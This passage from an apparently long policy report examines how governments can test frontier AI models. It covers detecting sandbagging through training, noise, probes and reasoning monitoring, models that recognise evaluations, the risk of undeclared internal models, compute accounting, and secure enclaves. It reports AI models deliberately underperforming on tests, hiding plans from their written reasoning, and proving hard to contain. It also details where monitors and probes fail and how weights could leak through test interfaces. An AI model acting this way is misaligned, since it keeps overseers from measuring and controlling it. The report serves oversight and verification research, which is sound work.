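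Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models may have been easier to unlock than a model that underperforms to achieve a goal of its own. They also studied only a few models and used tests with clear right answers. Their result supports asking for the right to train models, but training may not always reveal held-back abilities.

### Noise, internals and written reasoning

Another check adds small random changes to a model's weights, or to its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. These changes should slightly lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, they may disrupt the mechanism that suppresses the ability before they damage the ability itself, which can raise the score. Earlier researchers had seen such improvements. AISI's study tried the method only after the game and got ambiguous results, possibly because the noise also raised the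 scores of under-elicited models. Taylor and colleagues judged that with great effort the method might have come close to the results of training, but with false alarms.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, such as one that appears when the model is told to lie. The blue team's probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to use them as evidence.

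Soopal and colleagues built a probe that perfectly separated a sandbagging model from the original, but it also flagged 99 percent of the examples from honest models that had gone through similar extra training, so it was detecting the training. When they built probes using honest, similarly trained models for comparison, the best version met their standard in only two of five attempts on models it hadn't seen. A government would need suitable comparison models from the developer, and it would have to test the probe on honest models before trusting it when it flags a model.

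A model that plans to fail a test may mention the plan in its written reasoning. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, but the monitoring depends on the model revealing its plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

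Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

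Deciding to fail a multiple-choice question takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute maths problem, so reasoning that doesn't mention a plan to fail is now weak evidence that a model tried its best. Reasoning that does mention one is still strong evidence that the model held back, and testers can collect it with almost no effort if the developer lets them see the original text.

### When a model suspects a test

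To hold back its abilities only during tests, a model must be able to recognise when it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a series of tests on unreleased models. In one, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

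The 96 percent figure shows that Mythos 5.2 nearly always suspected it was being tested, which is one condition for selective underperformance. It doesn't show that the model's capability scores are too low, because it comes from a test of behaviour, not skill, and a model that suspects a test may still try its hardest.

This also makes it hard for testers to find out whether the model does better when it doesn't suspect a test. If the same rate applied to 1,000 runs of a hacking test, only about 40 would contain no mention of a possible test. A success rate measured on 40 runs has a margin of error of up to 15 points either way, so testers couldn't detect a moderate difference. The model might have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs too, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested.

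Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked the awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection applies equally to capability tests, where a government needs to know by how many points, if any, the awareness lowers a model's score.

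Some evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when researchers made them more aware of being tested. On programming tasks, however, the models wrote that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. It may therefore be harder for models to underperform deliberately on tests that require a working program than on multiple-choice questions, which is encouraging for measurements of hacking skill. But the researchers set out to provoke this behaviour, and models may behave differently unprompted.

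Testers could measure the effect directly by giving a model the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like a customer's ordinary work. If the model solves 60 percent of the disguised tasks and 40 percent of the obvious ones, recognising the test probably lowered its score by 20 points. Equal scores are informative only if the model did not recognise the disguised tasks as tests.

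### The cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed American emissions tests in the laboratory but exceeded the limits on the road. The cars' software detected tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running, and turned the pollution controls fully on during them.

In the spring of 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on public roads. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that the instruments were not at fault. The researchers published their report in May 2014, and California's regulator followed up with its own tests. Regulators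 then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for the next year without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to pass the laboratory tests.

The car would have kept passing the usual laboratory tests. The researchers succeeded because they measured it in conditions that its software treated as ordinary driving. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with what it does for real users. If customers regularly get a model to find serious software flaws that it missed in a government test, the test understated the model's abilities, whatever the cause.

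This comparison has two drawbacks. First, an ability can stay hidden in ordinary use, because few customers try to do the dangerous things that governments test for, and safeguards block many who do. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, polluted on every trip. Second, the evidence arrives after release. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years before the evidence emerged. A developer could provide some of this evidence earlier by sharing records of how its staff used the model before launch, when they may have given it harder work than any test.

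### Which access each check needs

Developers already frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Most of the other checks need something more:

| Check | Safeguards off | Training allowed | Original reasoning visible | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the developer's scores | Yes | No | No | Full internal results and test settings |
| Scaling curve | Yes | No | No | Scores and computing power for earlier models |
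| Train on the task | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Add noise | Yes | No | No | Ability to alter weights or activations |
| Probes | Preferably | No | No | Activations and honest comparison models |
| Read the reasoning | Preferably | No | Yes | None |
| Compare test-like and disguised tasks | Yes | No | Helpful | Examples of realistic use |
| Compare with real use | No | No | Helpful | Records of staff and customer use |

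Governments should probably ask first for internal results and unedited reasoning. The developer already has both, and sharing them reveals less about how it built the model than giving access to activations would. Permission to train the model is more useful against sandbagging, because training is the only one of these checks that has fully restored a hidden ability when the testers didn't know which model had one.

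The developer could keep the weights and train the model on its own machines, using examples the testers supply, then let them question the resulting model. The testers would have to trust that the developer had done the training, unless an attested chip recorded it.

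## Can a government learn of models it was never shown?

Hashes, attestation and sandbagging tests all start with a model the developer has handed over, so none of them can reveal a model the developer withheld.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a developer lists three models. Inspectors can confirm that the list is correct by examining those models. To confirm that it is complete, they would have to show that the developer has no fourth model, and examining the three doesn't help with that. Nuclear inspectors learned the difference in Iraq, and by 1996 the IAEA was seeking documents to support the "correctness and completeness" of what Iraq had declared.

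### Iraq before and after 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Together these took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

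In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that was usable for nuclear weapons, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq admitted more each time the pressure or the evidence grew. This sequence combines Thorne's account with the agency's own chronology, IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991):

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared | What had just happened |
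|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Nothing | The Security Council had demanded a declaration |
| 27 April | Some nuclear material and facilities | The IAEA had asked Iraq to clarify its first answer |
| 7 July | A large secret programme to enrich uranium | Inspectors had photographed the equipment |
| 27 July | A secret programme to make reactor fuel and extract plutonium from it | The Security Council had set a deadline for a full list of sites |
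| 14 October | Research on the weapon itself | Inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad |

The first clue to the enrichment programme came in May, when inspectors visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers. Workers had stripped the buildings, but the power supply was far too large for making transformers. After veterans of the American wartime bomb programme studied the inspectors' photographs, it became clearer that the plant separated uranium with huge electromagnets. In late June, guards at a military camp refused to let inspectors in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

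Iraq turned out to have nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The agency's inspectors had also missed violations in facilities they visited, where Iraq had secretly produced a few grams of plutonium.

The whole effort covered at least five enrichment methods and cost more than $1 billion, according to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). In August 1990 Iraq's leaders also ordered scientists to build a bomb from the highly enriched fuel that the agency was monitoring. They were to finish within six months, about as long as the usual gap between inspections, but Allied bombing stopped the work. Although inspectors had had sweeping rights of access for four years, this plan came to light only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq handed over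 more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

### The Additional Protocol

In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the IAEA's Iraq office, looks back on the case. In the 1980s, governments assumed that countries would keep their pledges, so the agency's job was to check what they declared. Baute considers this a mistake by the whole international community, because a meaningful system must also look for undeclared activity.

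The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each country can choose whether to accept. Countries that accept it must also describe every building on their nuclear sites and declare related research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors already at a site can ask to enter any building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can also take wipe samples to look for stray particles of uranium or plutonium, a technique that had helped expose Iraq's programme.

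Baute argues that with this authority, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. Tarmiya is a harder case, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there. Baute thinks they could have learned more about Iraq's intentions from a fuller declaration, published sources and information from other governments.

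### Models outside the agreement

Access agreements resemble the system that failed in Iraq, because the government examines what the developer submits. Brundage and colleagues list what else a developer may have: other checkpoints, internal research models, preview versions for partners, versions trained further for particular customers, weights installed in a customer's own data centre, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They call it "portfolio blindness" when auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. An accurate finding about the audited system can then give a false picture of the company.

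Many of these versions hardly matter. A model that a customer has trained to sort invoices, for example, is probably no more dangerous than the original. But an internal research model with no safeguards and access to the company's own systems could be much more dangerous.

The gap between internal and public models may also be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are "far more powerful" than the public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, an agreement that takes effect only when a developer plans a release would not cover their most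 capable models.

The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test scores to show how large the gap is. But an Anthropic spokesperson accepted the underlying point, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". CAISI may have tested some of these models, but outsiders can't tell which.

### What Anthropic showed METR

Developers sometimes voluntarily reveal a good deal about internal models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented". Anthropic shared internal models' test scores, forecasts for a future model, and figures on the computing power it used for different kinds of training, and it let METR interview relevant staff.

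The public saw much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

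METR saw the evidence behind the redactions, so a government with the same access could have learned the same things, but the redactions stop everyone else from checking METR's conclusions. An earlier Anthropic document shows how much a public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

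Even access this deep can't show on its own that a developer has shared every model. A reviewer would need independent evidence, such as a count of the computing power used, to notice that one was missing.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues split the problem into checking the declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. The second task has two parts: accounting for everything that known data centres do, and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

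| Layer | What it could reveal about an undeclared model | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work missing from the developer's declaration | Partly; some features are common, but secure versions may need new chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | No; could be added to existing chips once somebody develops the devices and the analysis |
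| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the developer declared | No; could also be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | A project that staff know about and inspectors don't | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Yes |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases or plans | Yes, for governments with the means |

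In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and using several would protect against the failure of one. In practice, a determined cheat could probably get around the three technical layers. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that rules on computing in data centres are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Both groups assume a government determined to cheat, so a company that is only careless should be easier to check.

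### A balance in chip-hours

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working for months, which is hard to leave out of a company's accounts. In compute accounting, the developer records what its chips did, and inspectors check the records. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. (One chip running for one hour is one chip-hour.)

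Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and reports on 90 days of work:

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 216 |
| Declared training runs | 90 |
| Answering customers | 80 |
| Research experiments | 25 |
| Idle time and repairs | 15 |
| Unexplained | 6 |

If inspectors can confirm the 210 million declared chip-hours only to within 5 percent, the margin of error is 10.5 million, and the unexplained amount could be anything from zero to 16.5 million. That rules out a secret training run on 20,000 chips for 60 days, which would need 28.8 million chip-hours. It doesn't rule out a run on 5,000 chips for 60 days, which would need 7.2 million, or a week of extra training on 500 chips, which would need only 84,000, less than 0.04 percent of the total. Compute accounting can therefore help to find a large new model but not a specially trained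 variant of an existing one.

The developer could also spread the large run over two quarters, using 14.4 million chip-hours in each and staying inside the margin both times. Adding the quarters helps if the measurement errors are random, because they partly cancel. The combined margin is 10.5 × √2, or about 14.8 million. With 12 million unexplained, the developer could have hidden at most 26.8 million, less than the 28.8 million the run needs. If a meter always reads low, however, the errors add up to 21 million and the run could still be hidden.

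False labels are a bigger problem than measurement errors. If the developer records a secret training run as computing used to serve customers, the accounts still balance. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the entries, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, or by comparing the computing recorded as serving customers with sales records. They would also need to know about chips the developer rents from other companies. If the developer finished training a model before the accounting began, that training run would not appear in the accounts.

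Power meters can show how hard the chips are working, but not which model is running. The electrical supply at Tarmiya similarly gave a clue to the plant's purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise the training. It would be easier if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like on the meter.

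They think limits on network connections are more promising. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a model for customers send out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to the outside could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. This would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment. But the developer could no longer switch those chips to training when demand from customers fell.

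Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lower two levels would miss undisclosed training runs, but at the third they could find major ones if compute accounting were adequate. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the third level might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. It would cost perhaps several million dollars a year per company. CAISI, which has agreements with five developers, has a total allocation of $10 million.

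### Asking the people who know

Developers already allow some interviews. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received answers to a questionnaire about the capabilities of Anthropic's models and interviewed a member of staff. How much interviews reveal can depend on who chooses the interviewees. Baute recalls that until 1995, Iraq tended to let inspectors meet only a "spokesperson" for each technical subject. After Kamel's defection, the inspectors could talk to everyone relevant, and they learned far more. A government should therefore be able to pick names from a staff list and interview people separately to compare their answers.

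A whistleblower programme doesn't require inspectors to know whom to ask. Its chance of success depends heavily on how many people know about the undeclared model. If 200 employees know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. If only 20 know, it is 18 percent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a company where colleagues share beliefs, bonuses and a fear of dismissal.

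More than two dozen people spoke to Axios, which suggests that some staff are willing to talk. But a reporter can't inspect the company's records, and the employees had to rely on the reporter to protect them. A government channel would need to protect staff from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. It would also need to limit what they hand over, because staff can report that a model exists without sharing its weights or training methods.

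Tips can also be wrong. Baute warns that defectors may embellish or invent stories that nobody can check from a distance. While inspectors were absent from Iraq, from the end of 1998 until late 2002, governments took all kinds of speculation at face value. After inspectors returned, the IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and later searches supported that finding. A tip about an undeclared model is therefore most useful if the agreement also gives the government a right to follow it up.

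### Intelligence and published evidence

Intelligence led to several of the discoveries in Iraq, and intelligence photographs prompted the search for the magnets. It would reveal less about AI models. Satellites can show new data centres and power lines, but Harack and colleagues conclude that one country can't reliably learn the details of another's computing without its cooperation. American law also restricts spying on American companies, which train most of the models that CAISI wants to test.

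Published evidence raises fewer legal problems and can be direct. Mills notes that Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude. Anyone who read the news could then ask whether that version was on the list the company had given the government. This method finds only the models that a company chooses to publicize.

### What a developer could agree to now

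A voluntary agreement could commit the developer to listing all models above an agreed size or level of capability, including those it doesn't plan to release, and to notifying the government whenever it adds one. It could also include a quarterly balance of chip-hours, interviews with staff the government selects, and a promise not to punish employees who report an omission. Anthropic has already given METR some of this information, so such terms are plausible. Network taps and tamper-proof sensors would have to wait until the necessary hardware is ready.

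Some laws already require developers to report related information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Such a report might reveal an internal model, but only after something had gone wrong. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes a threshold of training computation. But the act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

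None of these laws gives CAISI or AISI a full list of models, but they make it riskier for a developer to submit a false one, particularly where lying to an official carries a penalty. A developer that described an internal model to California but left it off the list it gave CAISI would have contradicted itself in writing, though officials would notice only if California and CAISI compared what they had received.

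## How can testers get deep access without exposing the weights?

To train a model, read its unedited reasoning or account for the developer's chips, testers need far more access than an ordinary customer has. A thief with the same access could do great damage. Arms inspectors faced a similar problem in chemical plants, where the evidence they needed was close to the host's business secrets. They found a workable solution, but governments never agreed on one for biological weapons.

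### What each side has to protect

The weights are the developer's most valuable secret. The developer may not notice if someone copies them, and it can't get the copy back or cancel it like a stolen password. A thief can pass copies to others and run the model on computers the developer doesn't control, without the filters, usage limits and account bans that protect the public service. Trained refusals are little help, because the thief can train the model to stop refusing.

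The developer also needs to protect its training methods and the model's design, which would help a competitor even without the weights. When testers ask for records of how people use the model, the developer needs to protect customers' conversations too.

The government has to protect its test questions. If they end up in a model's training data, later scores rise even though the model is no more capable or safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. A classified question can also itself reveal a secret. For example, a question about one step in making a nerve agent shows which step officials think matters. The answers are even more sensitive, and testers have to supply at least one answer if they want to recover a hidden ability by training the model.

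Developers' secrets have received more attention than testers'. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect both sides inadequately, especially testers.

### Managed access in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans weapons that a country could make in an ordinary-looking factory. A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a challenge inspection. This right covers any facility, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

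The host can't refuse the inspection, but it can manage what the inspectors see. The rules are in the treaty's verification annex, which the American government reprints on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The host must be told which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors enter the country. It can dispute the site's boundary, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits, photograph the traffic and may search departing vehicles, except staff members' own cars.

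Inside, the host may remove sensitive papers, log off its computers and cover equipment. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. For a group of sensitive buildings, it can use random selective access, which lets inspectors choose which buildings to enter but limits them to a set number or percentage. In exceptional cases, it can allow only one inspector into part of the site.

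In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question some other way. For example, a company that has covered a reactor because its design is a trade secret could lift part of the cover, let the inspectors look in from the doorway, or offer a sample from the drain. The host may not use secrecy to hide a violation. The inspectors assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, so they would record a refusal there.

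No state has tested these rules. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. States had instead asked for improvised missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. In March 2026 five European countries used a milder procedure to formally ask Russia for clarification. Russia answered eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), and France wrote to the OPCW about it again in May.

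Governments' reluctance to request challenge inspections is probably due in large part to the fact that a request amounts to an accusation. The accuser has to set out the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Most of the evidence that managed access works comes from routine inspections. OPCW inspectors have carried out several thousand at commercial chemical plants without the loss of trade secrets that companies had feared.

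The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted after its failure in Iraq, also lets a country ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, among other reasons. The arrangements must still allow inspectors to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency makes more than a hundred visits under the protocol in a typical year, so requests for access are routine. A government testing AI models would do better to make deep access routine too than to reserve it for a crisis.

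### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty on a large scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the laboratories involved, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Under pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev let British and American experts visit four institutes in January 1991.

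The three governments first had to negotiate the length of the visits, the boundaries of the sites, the size of the team and which vaccinations the visitors needed. The talks took so long that the Soviet side had time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of the aerosol test chambers and the plague research laboratories.

Russia agreed to a fuller process in September 1992. A British minister told the UK Parliament that officials had visited four Russian facilities under this process, in October 1993 and January 1994. In return, Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including drug companies' plants. Russia never opened its military biological sites, and the process collapsed.

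Other countries were trying to give the convention a permanent system. In 1992 a group of government experts began work under a United Nations mandate to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Formal negotiations followed in 1995, and by 2001 the negotiators had a draft protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it that July. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that the Americans were known critics of the draft, but that few states expected them to reject the negotiating format too.

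American officials argued that the protocol would put companies' confidential information and the country's own biodefence work at risk, and that it still wouldn't catch cheats. The concern about company secrets was well founded. A drug maker's production strain may take years to develop, and an inspector who left with a few cells could grow an unlimited supply. A stolen file of weights can also be copied without limit, unlike a chemical sample.

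Supporters of the protocol had good replies. Chemical companies had accepted inspectors, and the American chemical industry had helped design the rules that protected its secrets. Drug companies already showed their processes to the regulators who approve medicines. Britain had run practice inspections at drug plants and concluded that managed access could keep commercial secrets safe. The draft also gave the host much control over what visitors saw.

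That last reply strengthened the other American objection. A fermenter can make vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and workers can sterilise it in between, so a host that controls access has a good chance of hiding the evidence. Each further reassurance the negotiators gave companies reduced what an inspection could prove. The secrets were probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of a simple measurement to distinguish a weapons programme from a vaccine plant.

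AI testers are better off here when they ask a narrow question. For example, a yes or no can settle whether two sets of weights are identical without revealing anything else. The question of whether a company has any undeclared dangerous model is much closer to the biological question.

### From ordinary queries to a copy of the weights

Testers usually send a closed model questions over the internet, as customers do. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer's computers receive every question. Developers can promise not to log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a choice between the tester risking exposure of the questions and the developer risking exposure of the weights.

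Testers can measure a model's dangerous abilities by querying it with the safeguards off, and both CAISI and AISI have had this access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work, with daily contact during critical phases, helped testers find more complex flaws than single evaluations do. But the testers' accounts become worth stealing, because a hacker who takes one over can use an unrestricted model until somebody notices, although the developer can then shut the account down.

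For checks that need the model's internals, the developer can offer a controlled interface. Testers send training examples or a probe, and the developer runs the training or the probe on its own computers and returns the results. OpenAI has long let customers pay to train some of its models this way without giving them the weights.

The developer has to decide how much data the interface can send out, and a simple cap gives good protection. Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. A test run of 100 million tokens, AISI's limit in its attack simulations, produces roughly 400 megabytes of text. Even if testers could encode the weights in the model's answers, they would need 2,500 full runs to extract them all.

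Activations take up much more space than text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations take up 2 megabytes per token. Half a million tokens would produce a terabyte. A cap on outgoing data high enough for activations would be too high to protect the weights. The developer could instead run the testers' probe on its own computers and return one score per answer.

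Small outputs can also reveal part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities from OpenAI's public service to recover one complete layer from each of two small models for less than $20. The rest of each model stayed secret, and OpenAI changed the service. Developers should therefore review each kind of output separately, as well as the total amount of output.

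A controlled interface does not protect the government's secrets and may put them at greater risk. Testers' questions show what the government is worried about, and any training examples they submit also contain the answers.

Some evidence is easier to show on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material on site with only part of the auditing team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to show. They note that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and hackers hired to test their security. Testers can remember some of what they read on site, but a terabyte of weights is too much to memorise. Working on site suits records, code and interviews better than classified tests, because the developer owns the room and the computers.

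The opposite arrangement is to put the weights in a government facility. Officials can then run any test on them without the developer learning the questions. The framework the White House completed in August reportedly provides for such storage. There is some precedent, since Los Alamos National Laboratory installed an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers in 2025, though for research and not to test the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

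| Access | Checks it allows | What could leak | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Comparing answers before and after release; testing safeguards | The government's questions | AISI, CAISI and many outside researchers |
| Queries with safeguards off | Measuring dangerous abilities | The questions, dangerous answers and a valuable account | AISI and CAISI |
| Controlled interface to internals | Training on a task, probes and added noise | Questions, training examples and parts of the model's design | Paying customers, for training only |
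| Work on the developer's premises | Reading records, code and unedited reasoning; interviews | Methods that testers remember; what the testers are looking for | Financial auditors and security testers |
| Weights in a government facility | Any test of the weights | The weights and the software that runs them | Los Alamos, for research |
| Sealed enclave | Tests whose code both sides have approved | Anything that gets past a flaw in the enclave | OpenMined's partners, in 2024 and 2026 |

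### Testing inside a sealed enclave

"Enclave" is another name for the trusted execution environment that makes attestation possible. The developer sends in an encrypted model, the testers send in encrypted questions, and the chip runs the model on the questions without revealing the model to the testers or the questions to the developer.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal in which GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for AISI's confidential data. The enclave was on a rented Microsoft machine with an NVIDIA H100 chip.

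Each organisation kept its material on its own server and published a fake version with the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the two fake versions, then submitted the code with rules for what could go in, what could come out and when it could run. Staff on both sides read the code and could check the enclave's attestation before signing their approval. The real model and questions went to the enclave over an encrypted connection only after both sides had signed. The researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and erased the remaining data.

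The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on the test. A team that rewrote its test ten times a day would spend about four and a half hours a day on approvals, unless the two sides agreed in advance which changes need no new review.

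The rehearsal left two problems for the developer. The researcher could see the model's full design, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would harm the developer of a commercial model. A large model also needs many chips, and the timing of the messages between them could give away clues about how the model works. OpenMined later wrote in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test had not protected anyone's actual secrets.

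The second attempt was a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The questions came from a reserve kept by the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

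Using real secrets made the code harder to approve. Each side wants to read all of the other's code, because that code could send its data out of the enclave, but the software that runs Gemini is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code while a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include operations such as adding two tables of numbers and exclude anything that can send data out.

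Google didn't manage to do this for Gemini, because replacing all of its private functions with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't have all the code inspected or checked against the list, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud, so keeping AVERI's questions secret from Google depended partly on Google itself.

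That may be acceptable for a private benchmark, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to accept it for classified questions. A government could improve on it by choosing a different cloud company and running its own verifier, but it would still depend on the chip makers and on carefully written software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in that system, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed its privacy guarantees. One was a gap in the attestation measurement that a malicious insider could have used to run hostile code.

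The pilot used one chip and a small model. Trask and colleagues say that the next step is to use clusters of many chips, and that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing speed does. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that would protect both developers and owners of sensitive data. For now, an enclave is best suited to a fixed set of secret questions. Tests in which an AI agent uses the internet or a complicated set of tools would need many more openings in the enclave, and somebody would have to review each one.

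### How secure are the two sides?

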